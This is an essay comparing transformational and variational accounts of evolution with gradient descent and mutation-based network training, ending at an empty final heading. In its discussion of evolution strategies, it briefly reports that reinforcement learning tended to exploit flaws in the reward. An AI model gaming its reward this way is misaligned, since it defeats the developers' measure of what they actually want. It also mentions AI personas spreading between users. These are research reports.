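# Whether gradient descent fits the transformational picture that fails for evolution

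## Two pictures of how a species changes

There are two ways to explain how a group of things changes over time. In a *transformational account*, the group changes because every member undergoes the same change. In a *variational account*, the members stay as they are, but their proportions shift because some kinds die out and others multiply. Evolution by natural selection calls for a variational account, but many people, including many who accept evolution, explain it transformationally. For example, they imagine every moth in a sooty wood growing a little darker.

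The distinction also bears on artificial intelligence. Developers build most current AI systems by training neural networks, and the standard training method, gradient descent, alters a single network a little at a time in response to its errors. The transformational picture, which misleads people about moths, may therefore describe networks fairly well, even though people often describe training as a kind of selection, by analogy with evolution.

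### Stretching giraffes and ageing stars

The biologist Richard Lewontin drew the distinction in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (1983). He argued that every theory of historical change before Darwin was transformational. One of his examples was the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's explanation of the giraffe's neck, in which each giraffe stretched towards the treetops, its neck grew, and its offspring inherited the growth. The other was the stars. The population of stars changes because every star goes through broadly the same life history, from the main sequence to red giant to white dwarf, and then burns out.

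In Darwin's theory, by contrast, individuals already differ from one another, some types persist while others disappear, and the group changes without any change in its members. Suppose 90 giraffes have necks of 1.7 metres and 10 have necks of 1.9 metres, for an average of 1.72. A drought kills 80 of the shorter animals. The survivors average 1.8 metres, though no neck has grown. Lewontin thought that no other known historical process had this form.

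In *Zoological Philosophy* (1809), Lamarck argued that surroundings change an animal only indirectly, through its habits. A lasting change in circumstances gives the animal new needs, and it acts differently to meet them. When these actions become habits, the organs they use grow and the ones they leave idle shrink. Offspring inherit these changes if the parents share them. Lamarck wrote that giraffes live where the ground is nearly always bare, so they browse on trees, and that this habit, kept up "in all the individuals of its race", lengthened their necks and front legs. The account is transformational because the species improves through a change in every giraffe, and none has to die for that to happen.

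Alfred Russel Wallace, who reached the idea of natural selection independently of Darwin, contrasted it directly with Lamarck's explanation in his 1858 essay *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type*. In Wallace's account, giraffes with longer necks "secured a fresh range of pasture" and outlived their companions at the first shortage of food. Mayer (2009), who traced the history of the giraffe example, found that Darwin never drew the contrast so clearly. Wallace's essay also describes an imaginary species in a long drought. The feeblest variety dies out first, followed by the parent form. The best-equipped variety survives, and when the rains return it multiplies and takes over the empty country.

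Darwin was less strict. In the sixth edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1872), which Mayer quotes at length, he attributed the giraffe's long neck both to the survival of the highest browsers and to the inherited effects of using the neck more. Lewontin later wrote in The New York Review of Books that this concession to Lamarck was fatal to the project of explaining evolution variationally. "Fatal" seems logically too strong, because a process can both sort existing variants and alter individuals, and we can then ask how much each contributes. Darwin's mistake was factual, since the effects of use are not inherited in the way he needed.

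### What students believe about moths

In *Qualitative differences between naïve and scientific theories of evolution*, Shtulman (2006) examined how common the transformational picture is among people who have encountered Darwin's theory. He put 30 questions to 29 high school students and 13 university students, and to three people with doctorates in biology, whose answers served as a check on the test. The questions covered six phenomena: variation, inheritance, adaptation, domestication, speciation and extinction. Shtulman asked everyone to answer as Darwin's theory would have it, whether or not they believed it, so a wrong answer pointed to misunderstanding rather than religious doubt.

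One task concerned the peppered moth, which is usually said to have become darker on average as soot covered the English countryside. Participants received 25 moth outlines in five rows, which represented random samples that a naturalist might have gathered in 1800, 1825, 1850, 1875 and 1900. They shaded each moth in one of five tones from white to dark grey. In the ideal variational answer, dark moths appear early and become more numerous in each successive row. In the ideal transformational answer, each row is uniform and a shade darker than the one before. Shtulman compared neighbouring rows and scored a pair as transformational if the darkest moth in the later row was darker than the darkest in the earlier one, and as variational otherwise.

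Of the 45 participants, 22% were classed as variational, 47% as transformational and 31% as ambiguous. Participants were ambiguous if their four comparisons cancelled out. The three biologists raise the variational share. They all scored 28 or more out of 30 on the whole test, so they must be among the ten variational participants. The other seven were students, out of 42 who took part.

The scoring rule is a little harsh. If one moth in fifty was dark in 1800, a random sample of five would contain no dark moths about nine times in ten. A student who understood selection could therefore leave the first row pale and lose a point when dark moths appeared in the second. But the answers to the other questions fit the same pattern. In one question, a youth basketball team scores more points than it did the season before, and participants had to pick the explanation most like Darwin's. Only about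 half chose the explanation that more people had tried out for the same number of places. The rest chose explanations in which the players had grown taller, practised harder or gained experience.

People were also consistent in their answers. A statistical grouping produced 11 variationists (the three biologists and eight students), 19 transformationists and 15 people in between. The middle group had learned two Darwinian rules, that the fittest survive and that offspring do not inherit acquired traits, but had fitted them into an otherwise transformational picture. Of the 19 transformationists, 12 agreed that natural selection best explains how species adapt, even though they held a different theory themselves.

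We can't reliably estimate how common this view is among the public from a few dozen students at one summer school. But Shtulman, Neal and Lindquist (2016), in *Children's Ability to Learn Evolutionary Explanations for Biological Adaptation*, drew on a much larger literature when they attributed the same view to most adults. On this view, all members of a species change together, and mutations arise in the direction that helps. The view is also hard to change. After a ten-minute tutorial, children aged 7 to 12 and adults had clearly learned the principles of selection, but they still offered explanations based on need, growth or creation nearly as often as before.

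### The shared essence

Shtulman traces the error to *essentialism*, the assumption that members of a species share a hidden nature that determines how they look and behave. He illustrates the consequence with two diagrams of four generations of moths. In the variational diagram, arrows run from parents to offspring. Some offspring differ in colour from their parents by chance, and circles mark the few moths that go on to breed. In the transformational diagram, an "average moth" represents the essence of the species in each generation. This essence changes from one generation to the next, and arrows run from it to every individual, so each moth gets its colour from the species rather than from its parents.

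Darwin's explanation has two steps. Mutation and sexual recombination produce differences, regardless of whether they are useful, and then survival and reproduction keep some differences and eliminate others. The essence picture merges these steps. Any change in the species is already an improvement, so the explanation doesn't need some individuals to survive and reproduce more than others. Shtulman also asked participants about woodpeckers with one-inch beaks whose only food lies an inch and a half under the bark. More than a third said the chicks would have longer beaks than their parents, because the birds need longer beaks to survive.

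It is less certain that essentialism causes the mistake than that people make it. Emmons and Kelemen (2015), in *Young children's acceptance of within-species variation*, asked children aged 5 to 8 whether all members of an invented species would share a trait or whether some might differ. The children accepted variation 41% of the time, against about 20% in earlier work with familiar animals. When the experimenters stopped mentioning what the traits were good for, the 7- and 8-year-olds accepted variation more often than chance. Talk of usefulness may therefore cause some of the error that Shtulman attributes to essentialism.

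Lewontin's transformational account overlaps with Shtulman's but differs from it. In Lewontin's account, the individual changes through forces entirely within it. It passes through stages that each prepare the next, as an embryo was once thought to develop. The environment can only trigger or block the process. The sequence therefore allows no shortcuts and has only one possible end, and individuals differ only because some got stuck at an early stage. Lewontin classed Marx's stages of history and Freud's stages of the psyche as transformational.

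Shtulman's version requires none of that. In his version the essence changes, and the transformationists he studied accepted almost any cause for the change, including growth, effort and some general law of improvement. When he asked how a wild grass became corn, most participants ranked sunlight, soil or rainfall above at least one of the factors that matter in breeding. Sunlight, soil and rainfall all act on a plant from outside.

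The two versions also differ over improvement. Shtulman's species becomes better suited to its surroundings, whereas Lewontin's stars do not become better at anything as they change from red giants to white dwarfs. Lamarck's giraffes do not fit neatly into either version. The giraffe makes the effort, but the height of the leaves determines the direction in which its neck changes, so the environment does more than trigger the change. For plants, which have no habits, Lamarck attributed change to nourishment, light and air.

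### Why the picture fails for evolution

The transformational picture is perfectly coherent. It is false of evolution because evolution lacks two things that the picture needs.

Biologists call mutation "random" in the sense that it has no tendency to favour a change because the change would help the organism. Mutations have causes, but as Lewontin explains, those causes operate without influence from the organism's needs or its surroundings. *Bacterial mutation dynamics emerging insights into virulence evolution and drug resistance* (Alsalamah, 2026) reviews the classic evidence, which comes from bacteria. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that bacteria resistant to a virus arise at random times while a culture grows, rather than in response to the virus. Joshua and Esther Lederberg then copied colonies from one plate to another and found antibiotic-resistant bacteria in populations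 that had never been exposed to the antibiotic. Some kinds of mutation are still far more common than others, and some stretches of the genome mutate far more often.

Some biologists have challenged the convention. Monroe and colleagues, in *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana* (2022), reported that essential genes in thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories, mutate less than other genes, as if natural selection had favored protecting them. Radrizzani and Hurst (2026), in *The importance of genes does not predict their mutation rate*, examined more than 3,500 mutations of the bacterium *E. coli* and data from yeast. They found no lower mutation rate in either species for essential genes or for genes that code for abundant proteins. Even if the original claim had held up, it would have described something very different from Lamarck's theory, because protected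 genes would mutate less often but their mutations would still not be biased toward useful changes.

A more radical dissent, *Evolutionary honing in and mutational replacement* (2023), builds on a theory in which interactions among genes influence which mutations arise, so adaptive mutations are not accidents. Under that theory they are not Lamarckian either, meaning that organisms do not respond to an immediate pressure by generating the heritable change that relieves it. The dispute is therefore about how structured mutation is, and neither side holds that a woodpecker chick is born with a longer beak because it would be useful.

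Evolution also lacks a route from the body back to the genes. A giraffe might well stretch its neck a little by reaching, but this would not change the genes it passes on. The geneticist John Maynard Smith, reviewing a book by Lewontin and Richard Levins in the London Review of Books, compared heredity to a record player, on which a disc drives the speaker but nobody can cut a disc by singing at the speaker. Genes supply the information for proteins and for new copies of themselves, but a change in a protein does not rewrite the gene. As a young Marxist, Maynard Smith had run an experiment on fruit flies and temperature, hoping to show Lamarckian inheritance, but it failed.

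### Gradient descent and the four tests

A neural network is in effect a very large formula, and its *parameters*, or *weights*, are the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training task. For a language model, it might be how little probability the model gave to the word that came next. *Gradient descent* computes how the loss varies with each parameter, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this step from the adjusted network, often many thousands of times. Developers mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the direction from small samples of the data.

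*Selection*, by contrast, keeps or multiplies some existing variants over others because of how they perform. Gradient descent, as described, involves no variants. It changes a single network and calculates the direction of each step before taking it. The next step starts from the altered parameters, so training has no barrier like the one between a giraffe's neck and its genes. Gradient descent therefore appears to have both of the things that evolution lacks.

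If so, calling training "selection" is at least partly misleading, and the word matters in some arguments about AI. People say that training selects for certain goals or habits, and they reason from what natural selection did to humans to what training may do to machines. Some of these conclusions may depend on there being real variants that competed and lost, while others may depend only on training favouring whatever performs well, however the improvement comes about. Developers also do more than run plain gradient descent on one network. They sample many answers from a model and reinforce the good ones, try random changes, and choose among finished models.

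Four tests help to sort these cases:

1. Does an individual change, or does the make-up of a group change? This is Lewontin's original distinction.
2. Is each change already aimed at improvement? In *directed change*, what would improve performance sets the direction in advance. *Undirected variation* arises without regard to whether it helps.
3. Do real alternatives come into existence and then disappear? A variant that somebody could have built, but that never existed, has not lost a competition.
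4. Does the drive come from inside the thing that changes, or from outside it? Lewontin's version of the transformational account demands an inner drive, and Shtulman's does not.

The biological and astronomical examples already give four different sets of answers.

| Example | What changes | Aimed at improvement? | Real alternatives lost? | Source of the drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamarck's giraffes | Each individual | Yes | No | Inside, though the trees set the direction |
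| Lewontin's stars | Each individual | No | No | Inside |
| Shtulman's essence picture | The essence, and through it every member | Yes | No | Left open |
| Wallace's giraffes | The make-up of the group | No | Yes | Outside: scarcity does the sorting |

A single process can also have a mixed result on the first test. In 1872, for example, Darwin attributed the giraffe's long neck partly to the deaths of shorter animals and partly to stretching.

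## One network trained by gradient descent

The case closest to the transformational picture is a single network that a developer trains once, from start to finish, by plain gradient descent. Commercial networks have billions of parameters, but two parameters are enough to show how a step of gradient descent works.

### One step by hand

Suppose a network has parameters w1 and w2, and its loss is (w1 − 3)² + 2(w2 + 1)². The loss is zero at w1 = 3 and w2 = −1. Training begins at, say, (0, 0), where the loss is 9 + 2 = 11.

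The *gradient* is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that give how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Here the slopes are 2(w1 − 3) and 4(w2 + 1), which are −6 and 4 at the starting point, so the loss would fall if w1 rose or w2 fell. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small number, the *step size* or *learning rate*, and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a step size of 0.1, w1 rises by 0.6 and w2 falls by 0.4. The network is now at (0.6, −0.4), and its loss is 5.76 + 0.72 = 6.48.

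The next step starts from there, where the slopes are −4.8 and 2.4. It moves the network to (1.08, −0.64) and lowers the loss to about 3.95. After twenty steps the loss is about 0.001.

The slopes at a point describe the loss only near that point. Extrapolating from the slopes at (0, 0) gives a drop of 5.2 for the first step, but the loss fell by only 4.52 because the slopes flatten along the way. A longer step can raise the loss. With a step size of 1, the first step would take the network to (6, −4), where the loss is 27. Training would continue from there, since plain gradient descent does not include a test of whether the new network is better than the old one. The textbook chapter *Landscapes and Gradient Descent* analyses two-parameter valleys like this one and relates the largest safe step size to their curvature, which gives a limit of 0.5 in this example.

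### How backpropagation finds the direction

*Backpropagation* finds all the slopes with one run forwards through the network and one pass backwards. Nudging one parameter at a time and rerunning the network to see how the loss changes would also find them, but with a billion parameters it would take a billion extra runs for each step.

One example is a network that multiplies its input by a parameter a, then multiplies the result by a parameter b. If the input is 2, a is 0.5 and b is 3, the intermediate value is 1 and the output is 3. If the right answer is 5, the squared-error loss is 4.

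The backward pass starts at the loss:

1. The loss changes by 2 × (3 − 5) = −4 for each unit of output.
2. The output changes by 1 for each unit of b, because the intermediate value is 1. The slope for b is therefore −4.
3. The output changes by 3 for each unit of the intermediate value, because b is 3. The loss therefore changes by −12 for each unit of the intermediate value.
4. The intermediate value changes by 2 for each unit of a, because the input is 2. The slope for a is therefore −24.

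The method is efficient because each stage reuses the result from the stage after it. The backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward run, however many parameters there are. However, the method uses a lot of memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values until the backward pass needs them. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) lists these stored values and the gradients among the main uses of memory in standard training.

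Gradient descent uses the error at a network's output to calculate which way to move each parameter, and the next step starts from the moved parameters. Evolution has no equivalent of this calculation. In Maynard Smith's record player analogy, training a network is like recutting the disc by singing at the speaker.

Any account of improvement without selection has to explain where the beneficial changes come from. In biology, Gabora and Steel described a process in which, they claimed, adaptations could accumulate without variation, competition or selection. Zachar, Máté and Számadó (2024) replied that the process was "akin to learning" and that it produced adaptation only because Gabora and Steel had considered only beneficial effects. The objection is fair, but gradient descent can meet it, because backpropagation computes the beneficial direction from the error and nobody has to assume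 it.

However, the direction is good only locally. If the parameters a and b both start at zero, both slopes are zero, because changing either one alone leaves the output at zero. Training would never change them, even though raising both together would help. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent* lists such flat spots, called *saddle points*, as one of the two features that dominate the training of large networks. Developers avoid this one by starting from small random numbers.

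Second, SGD computes each step from a sample of the data, so a single step can go the wrong way even though the steps point the right way on average. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and two training examples with losses (w − 1)² and (w − 5)². At w = 2, the slopes are 2 and −6. Their average is −2, so a step on both examples would raise w. A step on the first example alone, with a step size of 0.25, instead lowers w to 1.5 and raises the average loss from 5 to 6.25.

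### What changes and what disappears

Training changes an individual network, moving it from (0, 0) to (0.6, −0.4), usually by writing the new numbers over the old ones. The account would not be variational even if every step counted as creating a new network, so that training produced a *lineage*, a line of versions each made from the one before. Each version would have exactly one successor, so there would never be two kinds of network whose proportions could shift.

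Each change is also aimed at improvement, with the two qualifications above, and no rival networks compete. Each step replaces the old version regardless of how well it performed. For example, the step to (6, −4) would have replaced a network whose loss was 11 with one whose loss was 27.

So far this looks a lot like Lamarck's giraffe. Even his rule about use and disuse has a rough counterpart. In the chain above, the slope for b is the error signal multiplied by the intermediate value, so if that value were zero, the gradient would not change b. Many developers also apply *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The gradient counteracts this shrinkage in parameters that help lower the loss, while unused parameters keep shrinking.

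### Copies with a shared essence

The transformational picture fits even better once a company releases the network. The company loads the same file of trained parameters onto many machines. When it replaces the file with a new version and reloads the machines, every copy changes in the same way.

Shtulman's diagram, in which an "average moth" gives every individual its colour, describes the copies of a model quite accurately, though it is false of moths. Each copy gets its behaviour from the model's file and inherits nothing from earlier copies. The file is a real example of the hidden nature that people wrongly attribute to a species.

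Large-scale training has the same structure. Developers often put identical copies of a network on many machines and give each machine different data. In the example with two losses, one machine would compute a slope of 2 and another a slope of −6. The machines average the two slopes and all apply the same update, based on −2. The copies are identical before and after the step, although they might look like a population.

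Released copies of the network behave differently from one another because they receive different prompts and because each word is usually chosen partly at random. These differences do not change the parameters unless a developer collects the conversations and trains on them.

The comparison also depends on who holds the model's parameters. If a company publishes them, anyone can download them and train their own copy further, and the company's next version will not replace those copies. These copies come to differ in ways they can pass on to further copies, as animals do to their offspring. Raymond Douglas, who studies agency and optimisation in AI, touched on this when discussing the risk of AI personas that spread from user to user. He thought it rather fortunate that GPT-4o was a closed model that OpenAI could shut off, and that most of the users involved lacked the skill to retrain an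 open one.

### An outside drive and many possible ends

Lewontin's version of the transformational account, in which change comes from an inner drive, fits much less well. A network left alone does not change. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, writes that today's networks start with virtually no information about their tasks and cannot yet do anything useful. They improve because a training procedure scores their outputs against targets and adjusts the parameters to reduce the gap. The developer chooses the data, the loss and the update rule, all of which lie outside the network.

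Gradient descent also doesn't require a felt need like the one that makes Lamarck's giraffe reach for food. It changes the parameters whether or not anything in the network resembles wanting or trying, and the arithmetic for a and b would be the same if they were settings in a spreadsheet.

The boundary between inside and outside is less sharp in some systems. For a model that predicts text, the target is the next word. Rothschild points out that in other cases the procedure has to compute the targets as part of the learning. When a program learns a game by playing against itself, its own play helps produce the target for the next update. But the developer still wrote the rule that turns that target into a change of parameters.

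Lewontin's stages also have only one possible end, whereas gradient descent can have many. The chain of two multiplications gives the right answer whenever a × b is 2.5. If training starts with a = 0.5 and b = 3 and takes small steps, it ends near 0.81 and 3.07. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. The end also depends on the order of the data. In the example with two losses, a network that starts at w = 2 and takes one step on each example reaches 3.25 if the first example comes first, and 2.25 if the second does.

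Both endings in that small chain compute the same thing, but separate training runs of a large network can produce different behavior. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), which compared ways to adjust language models after their main training, found that results varied more from run to run with reinforcement learning than with evolution strategies. We therefore can't assume that a finished network is the one outcome the task required. This variation departs from Lewontin's version of the transformational picture, but not from Shtulman's.

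### "No pool of candidates"

If training involves no rivals, it is odd that people so often describe it as selection. An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows what the two sides have in mind. In *Optimisation* (May 2026), Douglas distinguished two ways something can become good at achieving an outcome. In a *predictive* process, forecasts of how to achieve the outcome guide the behaviour, as when a hacker looks for a way into a secure system. In a *selective* process, something has selected the behaviour for achieving the outcome. Douglas listed "gradient descent on Atari games" as selective, alongside bacteria that develop resistance to antibiotics.

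One commenter objected that all the other examples of selection involved culling a varied population, whereas gradient descent has "no pool of candidates, no acceptance / rejection, no competition, really". A reply, apparently from Oliver Sourbut, said that the two processes are, loosely speaking, the same, since both work locally in a high-dimensional space with little or no foresight. One could also see gradient descent as "selecting among all the possible local steps", which compete on how steeply each would lower the loss.

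Sourbut had argued for the resemblance before. *Genes did misalignment first*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, credits him with identifying conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent are equivalent. The result concerns random mutations in the limit of small steps. The opposite view has also appeared before on LessWrong, where the index page on *Gradient descent* lists leogao's September 2021 post *Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms*.

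We can easily check the idea of competing steps in the first example. The network at (0, 0) could take any of the five steps below, which are all about the same length.

| Possible step | Loss forecast from the gradient | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raise w1 by 0.7 | 6.8 | 7.29 |
| Lower w1 by 0.7 | 15.2 | 15.69 |
| Raise w2 by 0.7 | 13.8 | 14.78 |
| Lower w2 by 0.7 | 8.2 | 9.18 |
| Gradient step to (0.6, −0.4) | 5.8 | 6.48 |

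Sourbut's description is mathematically sound. A single gradient is enough to rank every small step, including the infinitely many that are not in the table. Among steps of the same small length, the one gradient descent takes has the best forecast.

But gradient descent would construct only the last network in the table. The online tutorial *Local optimization* describes a method called *random search*, which does construct alternatives. It draws several random directions, computes the loss at the end of each, and moves to the point with the lowest loss. If it drew the first four steps in the table, it would construct four networks, keep the one with a loss of 7.29 and discard the other three.

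Popular explanations can blur this difference. For example, *Supplement to Why AI alignment could be hard* introduces gradient descent by first describing a search that tries small tweaks to a model until one does better. Researchers also use the terms loosely. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* defines search as evaluating several candidates before returning the best, and notes that the researcher Abram Demski calls this "selection". Yet the same post describes gradient descent as a search over programs and discusses what it "selects for", even though each step of plain gradient descent evaluates only one network.

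Candidates that were never built should not count as variation, because if they did, almost everything would count as selection. Lamarck's giraffe could have grown many different necks, and it grew one that reached the leaves. If the necks it never grew counted as variation, the longer neck would have outcompeted them, and Lamarck's theory would be a theory of selection. The contrast that Wallace drew in 1858 between Lamarck's theory and selection would then disappear.

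In practice, real variants can also be useful later even if they are of no use now. Among the Lederbergs' bacteria, a minority was already resistant before any contact with the antibiotic and could multiply once exposed. A single network has no such minority. If its task changes, the steps it did not take earlier cannot help, and new gradients have to move it from its current weights.

The commenter suspected that the lack of candidates affects results, and pointed to *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. *Evolution strategies* try many random changes to the parameters, score them, and move the parameters towards the changes that scored well. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* reports that reinforcement learning tended to exploit flaws in the reward unless the developers added a penalty, while evolution strategies kept the model's behaviour reasonable. It explains that evolution strategies optimise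 a whole distribution of solutions, which is harder to exploit than a single solution. But *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, as its title indicates, links the same family of methods to models losing abilities they already had. The methods clearly behave differently, but it is harder to attribute the difference to the presence of candidates, because reinforcement learning also scores many sampled answers before each step.

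Most of what Douglas wanted to say holds despite the objection. He warned that products of selective processes may work badly in unfamiliar conditions, and that they need not intend the outcomes they reliably achieve. Neither warning requires competing variants to have been eliminated. Both can apply to a network that gradient descent shaped directly, because the procedure responds only to performance on the training data. Douglas uses "selective" to mean "shaped by past results without foresight", and in that sense the label fits gradient descent fairly well. But each step does rely on a small forecast, an estimate of the local gradient. *Genes did misalignment first* treats this as the biggest difference from natural selection, which estimates nothing.

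### Random starts and noisy samples

Developers usually draw a network's starting parameters at random, and different draws can lead to different networks. This randomness can supply the missing variation only if the developer trains more than one network. When the developer trains just one, the networks that other starts or other training steps would have produced are never built. If the developer trains ten networks from ten starts and keeps them all, the population has variation but no selection. Selection begins when the developer compares the ten and discards some.

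A commenter on Douglas's post suggested that training applies selection pressure to circuits, or working parts, that already exist in the network's random starting parameters. Another commenter replied that, as far as they knew, this was false. Even if it is true, the selection is among parts of one network, and the network as a whole still isn't competing with other networks.

The noise from sampling the data is a better candidate, since it enters at every step and moves the parameters. It resembles mutation in one respect, which is that the difference between a sample's gradient and the full gradient has no tendency to help with the task as a whole. But survival and reproduction test mutations in evolution, while gradient descent has no such test for the noise. When the unlucky sample lowered w from 2 to 1.5, the procedure kept the result and continued from there. Biologists use the word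 *drift* for change that happens by chance without any sorting, and the noise in training is closer to drift than to selection. Later gradients may correct a bad step, but they do so by moving the same network back.

The learning rate has an effect that comes closer to sorting. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent* describes how the learning rate "selects among local minima" according to their sharpness. A *local minimum* is the bottom of a valley in the loss, and a sharp one has steep sides. If the valley is steep enough, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, until the network leaves. In a gentler valley, the network can settle with the same step size. Large steps therefore favour gentle valleys over steep ones. But this sorts places where a network could settle, not networks, since the same network leaves the steep valley and later settles in the gentle one.

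## A network mutated at random and kept if it does better

A computer can also train a single network without calculating a gradient. It changes the parameters at random, measures the loss again, and keeps or undoes the change depending on the result. Like mutations, the changes arise regardless of whether they help, so this method looks much more like evolution than backpropagation does. Yet if the changes are small enough, the parameters move, on average, as they would under gradient descent.

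### The procedure

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, derived this result for a very simple method. Starting from a network with loss U, the computer repeats three steps:

1. It adds a random number to every parameter, drawing each number separately from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². A typical parameter therefore changes by about σ.
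2. It measures the change in the loss, ΔU.
3. It accepts the mutated network with probability min(1, e^(−βΔU)). Otherwise it restores the old one.

This rule always accepts a mutation that lowers the loss, and it sometimes accepts one that raises it. A larger value of the number β makes the rule stricter. With β = 100, a mutation that raises the loss by 0.01 has a 37% chance of acceptance, and one that raises it by 0.05 has less than a 1% chance. If β is infinite, the rule rejects every mutation that raises the loss. Physicists have used the same rule since the 1950s to simulate particles, where β is the inverse of temperature.

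### Why the average step points downhill

When a mutation is small, the slopes at the current parameters predict its effect on the loss almost exactly. Each mutation has an equally likely mirror image, which changes every parameter by the same amount in the opposite direction. If one lowers the loss by d, the other raises it by d.

The rule always accepts the downhill mutation and accepts the uphill one with probability e^(−βd), which is about 1 − βd when βd is small. The two would cancel out if the rule accepted them equally often, but it accepts the uphill one slightly less often, so the average movement from the pair is βd/2 times the downhill mutation.

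To average over all the pairs, we split each mutation into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has almost no effect on the loss, so movements to either side are equally common and average to zero. Suppose the part along the gradient moves the network a distance u downhill, and the gradient has length G. Then d = Gu, and the pair contributes an average downhill movement of βGu²/2. Since the average of u² is σ², the average step has length βσ²G/2, which is a step of gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

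Whitelam and colleagues reach the same formula by tracking the whole probability distribution over the parameters. They also derive the noise around the average, which has a variance of σ² per step in every parameter.

When β is infinite, the average step still points straight down the gradient, but its length is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, however steep the slope is. The slope doesn't affect the length because acceptance depends only on whether the loss rose, not on how much. Whitelam and colleagues compare this case to clipped gradient descent, in which developers limit the length of each step.

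### A small drift in a lot of noise

Suppose a network has 100 parameters and a gradient of length 0.1, with β = 100 and σ = 0.01. The learning rate is 100 × 0.0001 / 2 = 0.005, so the average step has length 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005. But each mutation changes every parameter by about 0.01, so its total length is about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1, which is 200 times the length of the average step.

You could not tell from a single mutation that the procedure follows the gradient on average. A typical mutation points about 84 degrees away from the gradient, which is nearly perpendicular. The rule accepts about 96 of every 100 mutations, and the entire downhill drift comes from rejecting the other four or so. We would have to repeat the step about 40,000 times from the same starting point to make the noise in the average as small as the average step.

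The loss is less noisy than the parameters because only movement along the gradient affects it much. In that direction, the random movement is about 0.01 per step, 20 times the drift. Drift grows in proportion to the number of steps and noise only in proportion to the square root of that number, so if the slope stayed the same, the drift would equal the noise after about 400 steps.

### The match in simulations

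Whitelam and colleagues first trained a network with 90 parameters to reproduce one cycle of a sine wave. They set β to infinity and used tiny mutations, with σ at about 0.0000025. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent. After about ten million mutations, the average of 1,000 runs was close to the network that gradient descent reached in a million steps, though the largest parameters differed somewhat.

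They then repeated the comparison on a deeper network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. The average of 100 runs was "essentially identical" to gradient descent. With mutations a thousand times larger, the two no longer matched. Networks can still learn when mutations are somewhat too large to match gradient descent, but they follow a different path. Mutations above a certain size stop them from learning.

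The match was hardest to see at finite β. With β = 1,000 and a single hidden layer of 256 units, individual runs barely resembled gradient descent, and the match appeared only in the average of 1,000 runs. All the networks learned simple curves with one input and one output, so the simulations mainly confirm the algebra. The algebra does not depend on the network's design, although the design probably affects how small a mutation has to be.

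### Rejection without a population

Whitelam and colleagues remark that "a population of individuals is not required". They average over many runs, but the runs never interact, and the same drift acts within each one. A single lineage can therefore undergo both variation and rejection.

The four tests give different results here than they did for Wallace's giraffes. The mutations are undirected, and real alternatives disappear, because the computer builds each rejected mutant and measures its loss before discarding it. The acceptance rule drives the change from outside. But there is no group whose make-up could shift, because at most two versions of the network exist at any moment and only one of them continues.

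It is debatable whether this counts as natural selection. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, defines a broader category called "cumulative selection". A system belongs to it if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. Arthur shows that Lewontin's (1970) conditions for natural selection are a special case that adds a population and reproduction.

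Arthur's main illustration is a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels, adapted from Richard Dawkins. At one guess per second, spinning all the wheels at random would take about 10^25 years to hit a particular phrase. If each wheel stayed put once it showed the right letter, the search would take about ten minutes at most. Because there is only one lock and it never reproduces, Arthur concludes that it reaches the phrase by cumulative selection but not by natural selection. The lock is an easier problem than training a network, since the searcher learns which letters are right, while the loss is a single score for all the parameters together. But it supports the same point about populations, that selection needs only two variants to compare.

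### Why the noise does not prevent learning

The random movement is 200 times as long as the useful step in a network with 100 parameters, but that ratio doesn't show that the method would fail in a network with a million. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, argues that the number of parameters is the wrong thing to count, because sideways movement does harm only where the loss curves upwards. In a direction where the loss is flat, the network can move without getting worse.

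He estimates that mutation is slower than gradient descent by a factor of 2π times the *effective rank*, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest curvature. In trained networks a few directions curve sharply and most are almost flat. Measurements suggest that the curvatures, ranked from largest to smallest, fall off roughly as 1/k^a, where k is the rank and a lies between about 0.8 and 1.3. The formula then gives these slowdowns:

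| Parameters | All directions equally curved | a = 0.8 | a = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,300 | 97 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,300,000 | 470 | 24 |

Whitelam calls this a scaling argument rather than a proof, because it assumes that the curvature of the loss is positive in every direction and stays fixed. Real networks can violate both assumptions.

The same paper extends the correspondence to a parent with several offspring, in which the best offspring replaces the parent unless the parent is better than all of them. The average path is again gradient descent with steps of fixed length. With 100 offspring per generation instead of one, the network descends only about six times as fast per generation but needs a hundred times as many loss measurements. In a test with five offspring and a network of 241 parameters, the average loss over 480 runs followed gradient descent until the gradient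 became so small that the curvature of the loss mattered over the distance of a single mutation.

*Beyond Backpropagation* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the method also works on a more realistic task. Zhao trained networks to recognise handwritten digits by changing one parameter at a time and keeping the change if the loss did not rise. A five-layer network with about 335,000 parameters reached 98.30% accuracy on new digits, against about 98.19% for the same design trained with Adam, a popular form of gradient descent. Zhao's method took about 2.5 hours, and Adam took 23 minutes. After 48 hours of training with his method, a small language model predicted the next character of Shakespeare correctly 47% of the time, and it wrote a mixture of real and invented words. Zhao acknowledges that his method is considerably slower than backpropagation on transformers, the type of network used for the language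 model.

### From mutated networks to natural selection

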